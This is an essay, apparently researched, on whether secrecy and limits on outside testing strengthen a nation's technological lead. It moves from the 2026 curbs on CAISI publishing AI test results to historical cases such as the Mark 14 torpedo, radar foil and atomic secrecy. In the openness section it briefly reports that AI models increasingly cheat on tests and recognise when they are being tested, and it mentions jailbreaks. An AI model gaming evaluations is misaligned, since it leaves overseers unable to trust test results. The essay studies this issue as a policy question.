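# Whether restricting outside scrutiny of AI systems weakens or strengthens a nation's long-run technological position

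## What is being restricted, and the two arguments about it

In June 2026, Trump administration officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, to stop publishing reports on its tests. The unit would keep testing models and working with other agencies, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which drew on a Wall Street Journal report.

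Governments and companies that own a strategic technology have often stopped outsiders from examining it or disclosing what they found. Defenders of such restrictions expect them to protect a lead by keeping useful knowledge from rivals. Critics expect them to erode the lead by leaving faults uncorrected. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz made that case about the Cold War. Cryptographers, bomb designers and software companies had all argued over this before anyone tested an AI model, though often about different kinds of secret.

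Outside scrutiny means testing or criticism of a system by people who do not answer to those who build, fund or command it. CAISI is outside the AI companies, but not really outside the government that buys and uses their models.

### The AI terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Most of the leading American ones are closed, meaning the developer keeps the trained parameters, or weights, on its own computers and customers use the model by sending requests. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and test. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which lets a rival copy some of a closed model's ability without seeing its weights.

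CAISI began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. By May 2026 it had agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). UK AISI tests frontier models for the British government, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes it as that government's main office for overseeing them.

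### Four kinds of secret

An owner can hide what a system can do. Just knowing that something works can help a rival a great deal. *Information-Disclosure Risks and Benefits*, a guide to deciding what the US government should classify, gives the example of the atomic bomb. Once a country knows that a bomb will work, it can commit money to building one without fear of a dead end. Most AI test results are secrets of this kind. A report that a model can break into well-defended networks shows rivals where to put their effort and defenders what to prepare for.

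The Defense Science Board (1970), a panel of scientific advisers to the Pentagon, thought secrecy was most useful for details of how a system is built, such as detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques, and of little use for research. The nearest equivalents in AI are a model's weights and training methods. Outside testers who use a closed model through its ordinary interface see neither. Distillation, which trains another model on the closed model's outputs, partly gets around this, but any customer can attempt it, so keeping testers out would not stop it.

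Then there are faults, which are defects that make a system fail or let an enemy make it fail. One example is a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. A good description of a fault is as useful to an attacker as to the engineer who has to repair it, which causes much of the trouble in later cases.

Finally, a government can hide what its tests measure and what score counts as dangerous. The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), issued on June 2 and published in the Federal Register, set up a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and assigned the task of determining a threshold to the director of the National Security Agency. The White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models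 remains hidden* (2026).

Part of this secrecy is technical, since a developer who has seen the questions can train a model to answer them, and the score then means little. For this reason, *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) lists evaluators' unpublished test sets, along with developers' own secrets, among the things that need protecting. But a tester can hide the questions and still publish the test's purpose and pass mark. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, accepts that some details could help a cyberattacker and should stay classified, but objects that hidden evaluations leave people guessing whether a company passed on merit or through political favour.

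### Who may test, and who may publish

Permission to test is separate from permission to publish, and a government can grant one and refuse the other, as happened in the June decision. Testers can also limit disclosure to the maker, or to the maker and allied governments, or withhold a finding until a repair is ready (delayed disclosure). A maker that is told of a fault may fix it without any public report. Publication lets others check the tester's work and lets buyers compare products. It may also shame a maker into paying for a repair it would rather avoid.

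Developers who release a model's weights can no longer choose who examines it. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, announced that CAISI had evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026. Any laboratory with enough computing power could have run its own tests and published the results. Washington can therefore limit scrutiny of American closed models far more easily than Beijing can limit scrutiny of Chinese models already in circulation. This helps the United States if scrutiny mainly shows enemies which weaknesses to attack, because the Chinese models would suffer more from it. But if scrutiny mainly gets faults repaired, the Chinese models would benefit more.

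The people asking for access also want different things. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, distinguishes between governments, independent evaluators, and the security researchers who defend systems.

Governments want to assess a model's dangers, preferably before anyone else does. The June executive order offers American agencies up to 30 days with a model, under nondisclosure terms, before its developer shows it to other trusted partners. The European Union's AI Office can also require access, but RUSI stresses that its powers come from a published law, whereas the American threshold is not public.

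Independent evaluators check a model's safety and security to provide assurance, often in a hurry. Even with formal permission, they may be able to do little testing in practice. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) described testers who had days instead of weeks before a release and shared a single connection with other testers, quickly hitting its usage cap.

Security researchers mostly want to use the model to find and fix flaws in software they are responsible for. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations early access to its Mythos model for this purpose. A policy can give these defenders generous access and still exclude everyone who wants to examine the model itself.

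### Short leads and lasting ones

A country's technological position is its standing against rivals in what its technology can do, how reliable it is, how fast it improves and who adopts it. The US government treats adoption as part of this position. The White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025) set the goals of leading in frontier capabilities and getting American AI and standards adopted worldwide. A White House web page, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, predicts that whoever builds the largest ecosystem will set the global standards.

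A country can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. The strongest models of 2026 were American and closed. Yet RUSI noted that Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was the most downloaded model family on the sharing platform Hugging Face, and that Singapore's national programme was building on it. A country that preserves its lead in capability through a restriction might still lose users abroad.

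The effect of restriction also depends on the time horizon. In 1945 the Tolman Committee, which advised on what to declassify from the wartime atomic bomb project, thought there were probably good reasons for close control if war was likely within five or ten years, but that such control would weaken the country "disastrously" perhaps twenty years later. Quist reproduces the passage in *Security Classification of Information*, a handbook for officials who classify information at the US Department of Energy.

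Both halves of that judgement could be right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that secrecy sets a rival back once by twelve months but slows the leader's own progress by 5 percent for as long as it lasts. The leader then loses 0.6 months every year, which cancels the gain after twenty years. If the slowdown is 10 percent, the gain lasts ten years. This calculation assumes that the rival makes progress independently. A rival that relies on copying will slow down when the leader does, which makes the case for secrecy considerably stronger.

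Some secrets remain valuable even after a country has lost its technological lead. Quist notes that details of old rifles matter less once better rifles exist, but that a crude nuclear weapon would probably serve a terrorist group as well as a sophisticated one. The same reasoning applies to the concern that advanced models could help someone develop biological weapons, which Gizmodo lists among the worries behind the June decision. This is a serious reason for secrecy, but its aim is to prevent a catastrophe, and a country could act on it without believing that secrecy keeps it ahead of other countries.

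### The argument for restriction

Quist gives three reasons for classifying weapons technology: to keep the advantage of surprise, to prevent countermeasures, and to stop an adversary from building the same weapon. The same reasons could apply to restricting outside tests of a strategic technology, but each depends on a factual premise that may or may not be true.

1. A test produces information that the rival lacks. The premise is that the rival has not run the same test, stolen the result or made the same finding independently (rediscovery). It is weakest for open-weight models, which the rival can test at leisure.

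2. The rival could use the information. *Information-Disclosure Risks and Benefits* describes how: a disclosure can point to a promising field, show what is achievable and by what principle, or reveal where the leader is weak. It cites an estimate for an American warhead designed to hit hard structures. Development cost about $10 million, and an adversary who knew the technical approach could have managed it for about $2 million.

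3. Withholding the information keeps it from the rival for long enough to matter. The Defense Science Board guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on average, and advised against relying on more than one year for anything vital. Rediscovery can be much quicker when several countries work on the same problem. In March and April 1939, Quist recounts, three groups in three countries independently found the approximate number of neutrons that a splitting uranium nucleus releases, all within a few weeks.

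4. The leader uses the time to move further ahead. Quist states this as an assumption, and the Defense Science Board warned that a lead is transitory "unless each advance is followed by another". A leader who stands still gains only a postponement.

5. Secrecy costs the rival more than it costs the leader. For this to hold, insiders must find most of the important faults without help, and researchers at home must not lose much by working in ignorance of each other's results.

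General Leslie Groves, who had run the atomic bomb project, defended the last of these steps before a Senate committee in 1945. *Information-Disclosure Risks and Benefits* quotes his testimony: "If we have secrecy and they have secrecy, we will be ahead." If only the Americans were open, he argued, the other side would eventually pass them. Groves considered only what each country learns from the other. The opposing argument starts with what people within one country fail to learn from each other.

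### The argument for openness

1. The builders of a complex system miss some of its faults. The premise is that insiders are too few, or too narrow in their expertise, to catch everything that matters. Quist observes that a classified report may reach only a handful of reviewers, none of whom has the knowledge for an exacting review.

2. Outsiders find faults that the insiders missed. They need skill, time and adequate access, and the conditions that Axios described supply little of the last two. Access may not be enough in any case. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation group METR, told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and learn to recognise them, which makes it hard to infer how they will behave in ordinary use.

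3. Disclosure leads to a repair, and the repair arrives before an enemy exploits the fault. This assumes that a repair exists and that the maker bothers with it. It also assumes that the maker can reach every copy, which is untrue of open weights that people have already downloaded.

4. Published findings help researchers at home more than they help rivals, because they prevent duplicated work and sometimes supply a missing piece. The Defense Science Board believed that the American lead in microwave electronics and computing grew greatly after a 1946 decision to release wartime research. That was the judgement of well-placed scientists, and it is worth something, but they had no way of observing what continued secrecy would have produced.

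5. Users adopt systems whose weaknesses they can look up. The premise is that buyers read test results and give them weight against price and convenience.

6. These gains accumulate, and over the long run they exceed whatever rivals take from the same publications.

In *CAISI Letter* (Budd 2026), Republican senator Ted Budd applied much of this to AI. He wrote to two White House officials on June 26, asking them to let CAISI publish where possible. He argued that open findings benefit later researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He granted that adversaries might steal American technology. The DeepSeek example doesn't fully support his case, though, because a government could publish the flaws of Chinese models and stay quiet about those of American ones. Foreign buyers might then see the reports as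 advertising.

Some people have seen merit in both arguments. In 1956 the physicists Frederick Seitz and Eugene Wigner objected to one-sided exchanges with Soviet scientists. Quist quotes their warning that if the other side learned everything the Americans knew and gave nothing back, it would be "very hard to stay ahead in the game". Seitz later chaired the Defense Science Board task force that concluded in 1970 that the Pentagon would benefit from classifying perhaps 90 percent less scientific and technical information. The two positions are compatible if the 10 percent that stays classified is well chosen. An AI laboratory, for instance, can keep its model weights secret and still invite outsiders to look for faults.

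The two arguments conflict most directly over faults. The same Defense Science Board report called it "essential" to restrict information about major weaknesses in working systems, particularly before a remedy was ready, but added that the restriction must not stop anyone from recognising the problem or fixing it. This is hard to do, because the restriction often keeps out the people most likely to notice that a fault has not been repaired.

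## Wartime secrecy and the faults it hid, 1883 to 1945

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist who taught in Paris, published a study of military ciphers in a French army journal. He listed six requirements for a cipher that an army could use by telegraph. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not depend on secrecy and should do no harm if it falls into enemy hands. Only the key, a short word or number that sender and receiver share, has to stay secret.

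Kerckhoffs reasoned that because an army gives the same system to hundreds of officers and clerks, the enemy would eventually capture a copy or bribe someone who had one. Replacing a lost key takes a day, whereas replacing the system means designing a new one and retraining everybody. He also put little trust in inventors who vouched for their own ciphers, and thought the real test was whether a skilled codebreaker could break them.

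Kerckhoffs's principle is that designers should assume the enemy already has the design of a cipher, and so look for the weaknesses an enemy would find. This doesn't require an army to publish its ciphers, and armies that accepted the principle mostly kept theirs hidden. Hiding the design of a weapon can be worth more than hiding the design of a cipher, because most weapons have no equivalent of a key. If an enemy learns how a torpedo's fuse works, nobody can change a setting overnight to make it secret again. But the danger Kerckhoffs saw in untested ciphers applies to weapons too, and the US Navy encountered it in 1941.

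### The Mark 14 torpedo

The United States entered the Second World War with a submarine torpedo, the Mark 14, that often ran under its target, exploded early or failed to explode. Its Mark 6 exploder was among the Navy's closest secrets. Like older exploders, it could set off the warhead when the torpedo struck a hull, but it could also respond to the disturbance that a steel ship causes in the earth's magnetic field. This allowed the torpedo to explode underneath a ship, where there was no armour.

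Buford Rowland and William Boyd told the story in their 1953 official history of the Bureau of Ordnance, the Navy office responsible for torpedoes, in a chapter reproduced in ibiblio's *Torpedoes*. The Naval Torpedo Station at Newport, Rhode Island, started work on the exploder in 1922, and on 8 May 1926 a torpedo carrying it sank a submarine hulk on the first shot. The Navy didn't fire another live torpedo with the exploder at a ship before the war. Its other trials included about a hundred shots near the equator with instruments in place of warheads, but these trials couldn't show how a production exploder would behave against a real target after months aboard a submarine.

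The Bureau hid the magnetic feature from the crews who would have to use it. Their torpedoes carried the Mark 5, the same exploder without the magnetic parts. Even the men working on the Mark 6 had only a vague idea of what it was for. The secrecy lasted until the summer of 1941, when the Bureau began training selected officers and issuing a few Mark 6 exploders to the fleet.

The United States kept its magnetic exploder secret for fifteen years to stop other navies from developing countermeasures or redesigning their hulls, but the secrecy seems to have gained it almost nothing. Britain, Germany and Italy all had their own magnetic exploders before the war. Japan lacked one only because its navy thought them impracticable, and Rowland and Boyd suspected, on evidence they called inconclusive, that the Japanese knew enough about the American device to take precautions.

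The fault that crews noticed first was that the Mark 14 ran about ten feet deeper than its setting. Its depth gear measured water pressure at the torpedo's skin, where the flow of water past a fast torpedo lowers the pressure at some points. The gear therefore registered too shallow a depth and steered the torpedo down. Newport missed this because the recorder it used to check running depth also measured pressure, at a spot where the flow lowered it by almost the same amount, so both instruments gave nearly the same wrong depth. Newport also tested with practice heads that were lighter than live warheads, which hid more of the error. A technical history from the Naval Submarine League notes that the theory needed to understand the pressure effect was available in the 1930s, though most design engineers probably didn't know it.

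The Navy had warnings before the war that its torpedoes ran too deep. In 1938 a destroyer command on exercise off California found that half its torpedoes malfunctioned, and many surfaced with mud on their heads after hitting the bottom at 90 feet. The Bureau of Ordnance sent an officer to investigate, but he gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance. In October 1941 Newport's own tests suggested a depth error of four feet, but nobody told the submarine commands until the following spring.

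By June 1942 American submarines had fired about 800 torpedoes in combat. Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded the boats based in western Australia, had his crews fire a few more through fishing nets, and the holes showed that the torpedoes ran about eleven feet too deep. The Bureau of Ordnance criticised his method. In August, nearly eight months after the United States entered the war, the Bureau accepted that the torpedoes ran ten feet too deep, after the head of the Navy intervened.

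Correcting the torpedoes' running depth made it obvious that many exploded too early. The magnetic feature responded to how quickly the horizontal part of the magnetic field changed. This worked well where the earth's field points steeply downwards, as it does at Newport, and poorly near the equator, where the field is almost level. Crews believed about 10 percent of their shots exploded prematurely, while the Bureau's analysts thought 2 percent at most. A premature explosion can look like a hit through a periscope, so neither side could prove its figure.

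Tyrell Jacobs, captain of the *Sargo*, disconnected the magnetic feature on his torpedoes during his first war patrol, in December 1941, and got into considerable trouble for it. About eighteen months later, Admiral Chester Nimitz ordered the whole Pacific Fleet to do the same. The Naval Submarine League dates his order to 24 June 1943, but Rowland and Boyd date it to 24 July.

With the magnetic feature off, the torpedoes depended on their contact mechanism, which was also faulty. On 24 July 1943 the submarine *Tinosa* crippled a very large Japanese tanker, then fired more torpedoes at it from nearly ideal positions. Zimmerman (2013), writing for Defense Media Network, counts eleven duds. Lockwood, by then at Pearl Harbor, had torpedoes fired at an undersea cliff and dummy warheads dropped onto steel plates. The mechanism had worked reliably at 33 knots, but a square hit at 46 knots involved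 almost twice the force and bent the firing pin's guides. Glancing hits worked more often, so the best-aimed shots were the most likely to fail. A lighter firing pin fixed the problem, and by January 1944 almost all the torpedoes worked well.

According to the historian Clay Blair, whom Zimmerman quotes, the Navy needed 21 months of war to isolate all three faults, and crews fixed each one in the field against the Bureau's opposition. The Naval Submarine League is less critical of the Bureau, noting that it acted promptly on the firing pin once others had identified the problem. The Bureau had also received misleading reports. In mid-1943 the Pearl Harbor submarine command listed only nine contact failures in more than 1,800 shots.

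Secrecy explains the failure of the magnetic feature much better than it explains the other two faults. The depth gear was not especially secret. The older Mark 10 torpedo, in service since 1915, had no magnetic feature to hide, yet it also ran about four feet too deep, and the Bureau discovered this only around the time of Pearl Harbor. Crews already had the contact mechanism in the Mark 5.

Thrift is the more likely cause in those two cases. A torpedo cost about $10,000, roughly as much as a fighter aircraft without its engine, and during the Depression few officers would risk destroying one. The Navy set practice shots to pass beneath the target ship so that it could recover the torpedo undamaged. Nobody saw what happened when a torpedo hit a hull at full speed, or checked how far beneath the target the practice shots had passed.

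Secrecy kept the magnetic exploder out of the same practice shots. Rowland and Boyd point out that if crews had carried it in peacetime, every shot beneath a target would have helped to test it. Lack of money is a weak excuse, because the Bureau had protected this project's budget better than others. Admiral William Blandy, the Bureau's wartime chief, told the Newport station in 1943 that it could and should have done much of the work years earlier, even on peacetime funds.

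Some of the damage came from pride rather than secrecy. Newport had held a monopoly on American torpedoes since 1923 and had little contact with engineers elsewhere. In 1940 an informant gave the American naval attaché in Tokyo details of Japan's Type 93 torpedo, which was faster than any other known torpedo, had a much longer range and carried a larger warhead. Cox (2017) recounts in *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* that the Bureau dismissed the report, partly because it did not believe Japan could build a better torpedo than America's.

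But secrecy did protect that pride from correction. In 1939, after Newport reported unexplained early explosions, the Bureau let a physicist examine the Mark 6 exploder. He and his assistants found four causes in about a week, and he reported that Newport's engineers were not testing the device properly. The Bureau ordered corrections, but they were inadequate, and almost nobody else knew enough about the exploder to notice.

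German torpedoes had almost the same faults as American ones, which is a reason not to blame the American failures too heavily on secrecy. The German navy eventually court-martialled four senior officers over the faults. It had tested its magnetic exploder only a couple of times, without success, according to another article from the Naval Submarine League. Magnetic exploders were hard to build, and peacetime navies disliked blowing up ships to test them.

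American radar was also secret, but the Naval Research Laboratory disclosed everything it had to the Army and Bell Telephone Laboratories in 1937, and brought in the Radio Corporation of America a year later. It was possible to keep a secret from foreign navies and still show it to competent engineers at home. Newport hardly did so, and even the Navy's own submarine crews had no chance to complain until the war had started.

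Nobody can count the ships that escaped because of faulty torpedoes. American submarines sank about 1.4 million tons of Japanese merchant shipping up to August 1943, compared with some 5 million tons of enemy shipping over the whole war, or less than 30 percent of the tonnage in nearly half the time. The Navy also had more submarines later on, so bad torpedoes explain only part of the difference. They also endangered the crews, since a dud or an early explosion revealed that a submarine was nearby.

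### Radar-jamming foil

British and German engineers found the same weakness in each other's radar, and for more than a year neither side exploited it. If an aircraft drops thousands of metal strips, each half as long as the radar's wavelength, the strips reflect the signal strongly and fill the screen with false echoes. Germany's Würzburg radar, which directed anti-aircraft guns, had a wavelength of about 54 centimetres, so strips about 27 centimetres long would work against it. The British called the strips Window and the Germans called them Düppel.

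Each air force feared that the other would copy its use of radar-jamming foil, according to the RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window*. The Science Museum Group's *Packet containing sheets of uncut radar-jamming foil ("window")* adds that neither side was sure the other knew about the technique. Both did know, so each government was protecting a secret that its enemy already had.

The British had a workable version in 1942 and first dropped it over Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943. The Heinl Radio Business Letter (1945), an American trade newsletter, put the delay at fifteen months and cited it as evidence that the system was hard to put into effect. But Britain's air defence commanders had also resisted using it. On the first night the RAF lost 12 of 791 bombers, far fewer than usual, while German searchlights wandered and guns fired at random. The week of raids killed tens of thousands of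 people in the city.

Waiting may have been sensible, because in 1942 German foil would have blinded many of the radars that Britain depended on. By the summer of 1943 newer radars with shorter wavelengths were expected to cope better, and the Luftwaffe had far fewer bombers to send. It dropped foil over Britain that October with little effect, although foil helped it in a destructive raid on the Italian port of Bari in December. But German radar had helped to shoot down British bombers throughout the delay. Using foil earlier would have saved some of them, but it would also have given German engineers an earlier start on a defence, since an air force cannot keep foil secret once the strips have landed on enemy soil.

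Germany had more to lose from secrecy, because by then it was the side under heavy bombing. Histories of the radar war often report that Hermann Göring, the Luftwaffe's commander, stopped the trials and restricted the reports so tightly that engineers could hardly work on a defence.

The radar history page *Düppel considerations* summarises a wartime German timetable, which suggests that account is too simple. A conference of professors discussed the threat in January 1942. In October a section of the air ministry called for immediate action, and in December Hans Plendl, who oversaw high-frequency research, became responsible for starting work on countermeasures. In January 1943 the test station at Werneuchen reported on the jamming and recommended a method that already more or less existed. A fast aircraft shifts the frequency of its radar echo (the Doppler effect) more than slowly drifting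 foil does, so a radar that picks out the shifted echoes can ignore the foil. Engineers demonstrated a working version on 10 August, seventeen days after the first Hamburg raid.

So some Germans did have permission to work on the problem. The timetable doesn't show how many, or whether the people who built and operated the Würzburg sets had heard of the danger. Nine months passed between the call for immediate action and the raid, but little more than two weeks between the raid and the demonstration. Secrecy could explain the difference, but so could muddle or the usual lack of urgency before a disaster. According to a post on the military history site Weapons and Warfare, it was unclear in the air force as late as July 1943 who was responsible for high-frequency research. Secrecy probably did slow the German defence, but the evidence for this is much weaker than in the case of the American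 exploder.

### What the physicists kept back

The best wartime case for secrecy comes from nuclear physics. Quist recounts that a few American scientists began withholding their results on uranium fission from publication early in 1940 because they feared helping Germany build an atomic weapon. By the middle of the year this was common practice. The scientists did this voluntarily and kept sending the unpublished results to other Americans in the field, so their own research lost little.

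By the end of 1940, according to dates that Quist collected, people in France, Germany, the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and Japan had all begun organised work on uranium, in most cases with weapons in mind. The Americans therefore couldn't hide the idea of a bomb, but they could still hide measurements, including one of graphite.

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing too many of them. The two main candidates were graphite, which is cheap, and heavy water, which was very scarce. In the spring of 1940 Enrico Fermi and his colleagues at Columbia University found that graphite absorbed few enough neutrons to be promising. Fermi wanted to publish the result, but his colleague Leo Szilard objected, and the university sided with Szilard.

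In January 1941 Walther Bothe, one of Germany's best experimental physicists, made a similar measurement in Heidelberg. He found that graphite absorbed too many neutrons, probably because his sample contained impurities. The German project then relied on heavy water from a single plant in Norway, which Allied saboteurs and bombers attacked repeatedly. Fermi's team achieved a controlled chain reaction in a graphite reactor in December 1942, but the German project never achieved one.

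Had Fermi published, Bothe would have seen a much lower figure than his own and would surely have looked for the reason. American secrecy denied a rival the correction that open science normally provides. Germany's own secrecy contributed, since Bothe's report went to only a few readers and no foreign physicist could dispute it.

Historians doubt that the mistake mattered so much. Mark Walker, a historian of the German project, points out that another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, identified the problem of impurities in 1941. Army officials then judged that sufficiently pure graphite would cost too much and stayed with heavy water. In 1942 the army also concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and it never committed money and labour on anything like the American scale. Fermi's number might have saved German physicists some time, but Germany would still have lacked the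 industry to build a bomb. Keeping the number secret did the Americans so little harm, however, that even a modest delay to Germany would have justified it. Quist, who generally stresses the harm that classification does to science, thinks the secrecy was probably beneficial in this case.

The silence also revealed information. Early in 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, searched foreign journals for responses to his work on fission. He found none, and noticed that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet bomb project.

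Soviet spies had been sending reports on the British bomb project since the autumn of 1941, and these probably counted for more than Flerov's letter in the Soviet government's decision to set up its own project in February 1943. Still, Flerov's reasoning was sound. When a whole group of well-known researchers stops publishing at once, a rival can learn what they consider important, even if it learns none of their results.

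### Eleven thousand secret patents

Most wartime secrets were less dramatic than fission, and some of the people involved doubted that they were worth keeping. According to a 1946 report on the wartime scientific effort, quoted by Quist, enemy scientists had often discovered the hidden techniques themselves, and "our secrecy merely slowed down our own production". The report did not measure the slowdown, but the economist Daniel Gross (2022) has since measured part of it in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, using American patents.

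In July 1940 Congress allowed the Patent Office to order that an invention stay secret for as long as its disclosure might harm public safety or defence. Reviewers from four war agencies looked at the applications, and a single vote for secrecy was enough for an order. The office then stopped examining the application. The inventor could offer the invention to the government but had no right of appeal, and from 1941 risked two years in prison for disclosing it.

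The patent office issued more than 11,000 secrecy orders, covering about one patent application in 25. The share for radar reached 61 percent in the peak year. On 30 November 1945 the office lifted nearly all of the orders at once. Gross left out the atomic bomb project's patents, most of which stayed secret.

A simple comparison of secret patents with other patents would mislead, because reviewers chose the more important inventions. Secret patents eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents from the same class and year. (A citation is a reference in a later patent to an earlier one. In this period examiners added most of them, so they indicate which later inventions were closely related.)

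Gross therefore used the mass release, which meant that an invention from 1940 could spend five years under a secrecy order and one from the spring of 1945 only a few months. He measured how secret patents from each year differed from non-secret ones of the same class and year, then compared those differences across the war. He also examined about 13,000 patents that officials had reviewed but did not make secret. If something about the reviewed inventions had caused the effect, these patents should have shown it too, but they did not.

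Across all the patents, Gross found no effect of longer secrecy on whether later inventors built on them. He found one only among patents whose owners had no government research contracts. In that group, a secret patent filed in 1945 was nearly 15 percent more likely to receive at least one citation than one filed in 1940, which had usually stayed hidden for years longer. The gap came mainly from inventions that followed three or four years after the original, and then faded. Gross calls this a lost generation of follow-on invention rather than a permanent loss of ideas. He detected no effect on whether a patent became highly cited.

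Government contractors could ask permission to show a secret invention to people they needed for its development or manufacture, and they often had a ready customer. Gross detected no loss of later citations for these contractors. This fits the experience of the fission researchers, who also kept exchanging results among themselves. But contractors differed from other firms in many ways, so the finding doesn't prove that sharing prevented a loss.

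His evidence on commercialisation comes from one company, the chemical manufacturer Du Pont. He searched its product catalogues for 572 word stems for compounds and processes that had first appeared in wartime patent titles. About 10 percent of the stems from ordinary patents turned up, but almost none of those from secret patents did in the 1944 and 1946 editions. By 1949 he found no significant difference between the two groups. Secrecy evidently kept products off the market for a few years, though other products may have served the same purpose in the meantime.

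The effects on firms lasted longer. Among firms that had received at least one secrecy order in a field, Gross compared those with larger and smaller shares of their wartime applications in that field made secret. His estimates, which account for firms' pre-war records, imply that a firm with all of its applications under secrecy orders was 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field from 1946 to 1950 than a firm with almost none. The gap was still about 25 points in the late 1950s.

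For firms with fewer than 20 pre-war patents, the estimate for the first five post-war years was 67 points. This may be too high, because the most affected small firms seem to have been moving away from those fields before the war, although the estimate of that pre-war shift is imprecise. Contractors again showed no clear effect.

Some of these firms may have kept inventing without filing patents. Gross thinks they more likely cut research, because a switch to trade secrets should have shown up more among large firms. Either way, the harm fell mainly on small companies with no government customer.

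The orders did keep technology out of public view. Gross took words that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents and counted how often they occurred in other patents and in the books Google has scanned. Before 1945, words from secret patents were no more common than words from open ones. In 1945 the use of words from secret patents jumped, and it stayed higher for at least ten years. Other wartime security rules must have helped keep these words out of publications before then. The test also can't show what Germany or Japan knew, since spying wouldn't appear in published books or patents and an enemy engineer may have had the same idea under another name.

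The study therefore measures some of the harm secrecy did at home, but it does not estimate the military benefit or establish the total effect on American invention. The fields with the most secrecy orders were growing quickly both before and after the war, so Gross suggests that the overall damage may have been limited, but he had no clean comparison group to test this.

These results are consistent with Arthur Kantrowitz's later claim that secrecy works for short periods in emergencies. The wartime orders lasted five and a half years at most, and Gross warns that longer ones could have had very different effects. In 1951 Congress made the power to issue such orders permanent, but it required agencies to renew each order every year and provided a right of appeal.

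## Atomic secrecy, the Soviet Union and the case for openness, 1945 to 1991

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr argued against atomic secrecy before the Allies had built an atomic bomb. He escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and joined the British scientists working on it. By early 1944 he was urging the United States and Britain to tell the Soviet Union, then their ally, about the bomb before anyone used it.

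Aaserud (2006), in *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'*, recounts how badly Bohr's mission went. Winston Churchill saw Bohr on 16 May 1944, three weeks before the Normandy landings, and hardly let him explain himself. Franklin Roosevelt was much friendlier in August. But when the two leaders met in September, they agreed that officials should look into Bohr's activities and make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians. The Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitza had recently invited Bohr to Moscow. Bohr had refused, and the British Secret Service had helped him write his reply, but the contact still counted against him.

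Bohr's *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950) included parts of the memoranda he had written for the American government. He expected other industrial countries to be able to make atomic weapons before long, so any temporary advantage might matter less than a permanent danger to everyone. He thought that only international control could prevent a secret arms race, and that it required countries to open their laboratories, factories and military preparations to one another. He didn't expect one side to do this alone, but in 1950 he suggested that the countries with a lead should make the first offer, because they had the most valuable information to share.

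A government could accept all of this and still believe that openness would make it lose its lead. The bolder claim, that openness makes a democracy stronger than its rivals, also goes back to Bohr, though only through a second-hand account. In 1970 a member of the Defense Science Board's panel on secrecy recalled that Bohr had said soon after the war that openness was one of an open society's strongest weapons.

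### What the United States released and what it kept

After the war the American government was much more secretive about its atomic research than its radar research. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 prevented publication of most results from the bomb project. Wallerstein (1982), in *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science and Technology*, describes the Act's "born secret" rule, under which any information about atomic energy was secret from the moment someone produced it. But officials approved the release of wartime work from the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the main American centre for microwave radar. Even so, the wartime research office printed only 250 copies of its broad summary reports and tightly restricted them.

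The Defense Science Board credited the 1946 releases with widening the American lead. According to Wallerstein, they were also of enormous benefit abroad, including in the Soviet Union. Both judgements could be right, because publication can speed up progress in two countries and still widen the gap between them if one has more companies able to use what is published. But nobody measured the gap, and the American military also spent heavily on electronics and computers in those years, which would have contributed to the lead anyway.

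Despite atomic secrecy, the American monopoly ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, built with help from spies inside the American project. The Defense Science Board noted that Britain and China both developed hydrogen bombs quickly, despite elaborate American and Soviet secrecy. Britain tested one in 1957, five years after the United States, and China in 1967, less than three years after its first atomic bomb. These dates can't show how much sooner either country would have succeeded with American designs. Secrecy may also have done more to hold back countries with fewer physicists and less industry, a possibility the Board did not consider.

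The harm secrecy did at home is a little easier to see. The Board observed that research on civilian reactors sped up remarkably after the government declassified the field in the mid-1950s. Secret laboratories also had trouble hiring. According to Quist, the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, complained as early as 1949 that scientists feared they would never be able to publish. By 1970 one member of the Board's panel predicted that American weapons research would be "little better than mediocre" within ten years.

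In 1958 the United States and the Soviet Union both declassified parts of their nuclear fusion research, a rare case of the two rivals opening up together. Wallerstein reports that people generally credit this with advancing the field significantly. In 1968 Soviet physicists announced unusually high temperatures in a ring-shaped machine called a tokamak, but many Western physicists didn't believe them. The Soviet laboratory invited a British team to bring its laser equipment to Moscow and measure the temperature, and in 1969 the team confirmed the result. American laboratories soon began building tokamaks.

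The Soviet Union lost some of its lead in fusion by letting British scientists in, but its design became the standard around the world, which no Soviet announcement could have achieved. Fusion was an easy case for openness, though, because a working reactor was decades away and neither side expected a weapon from it.

### Kantrowitz's argument

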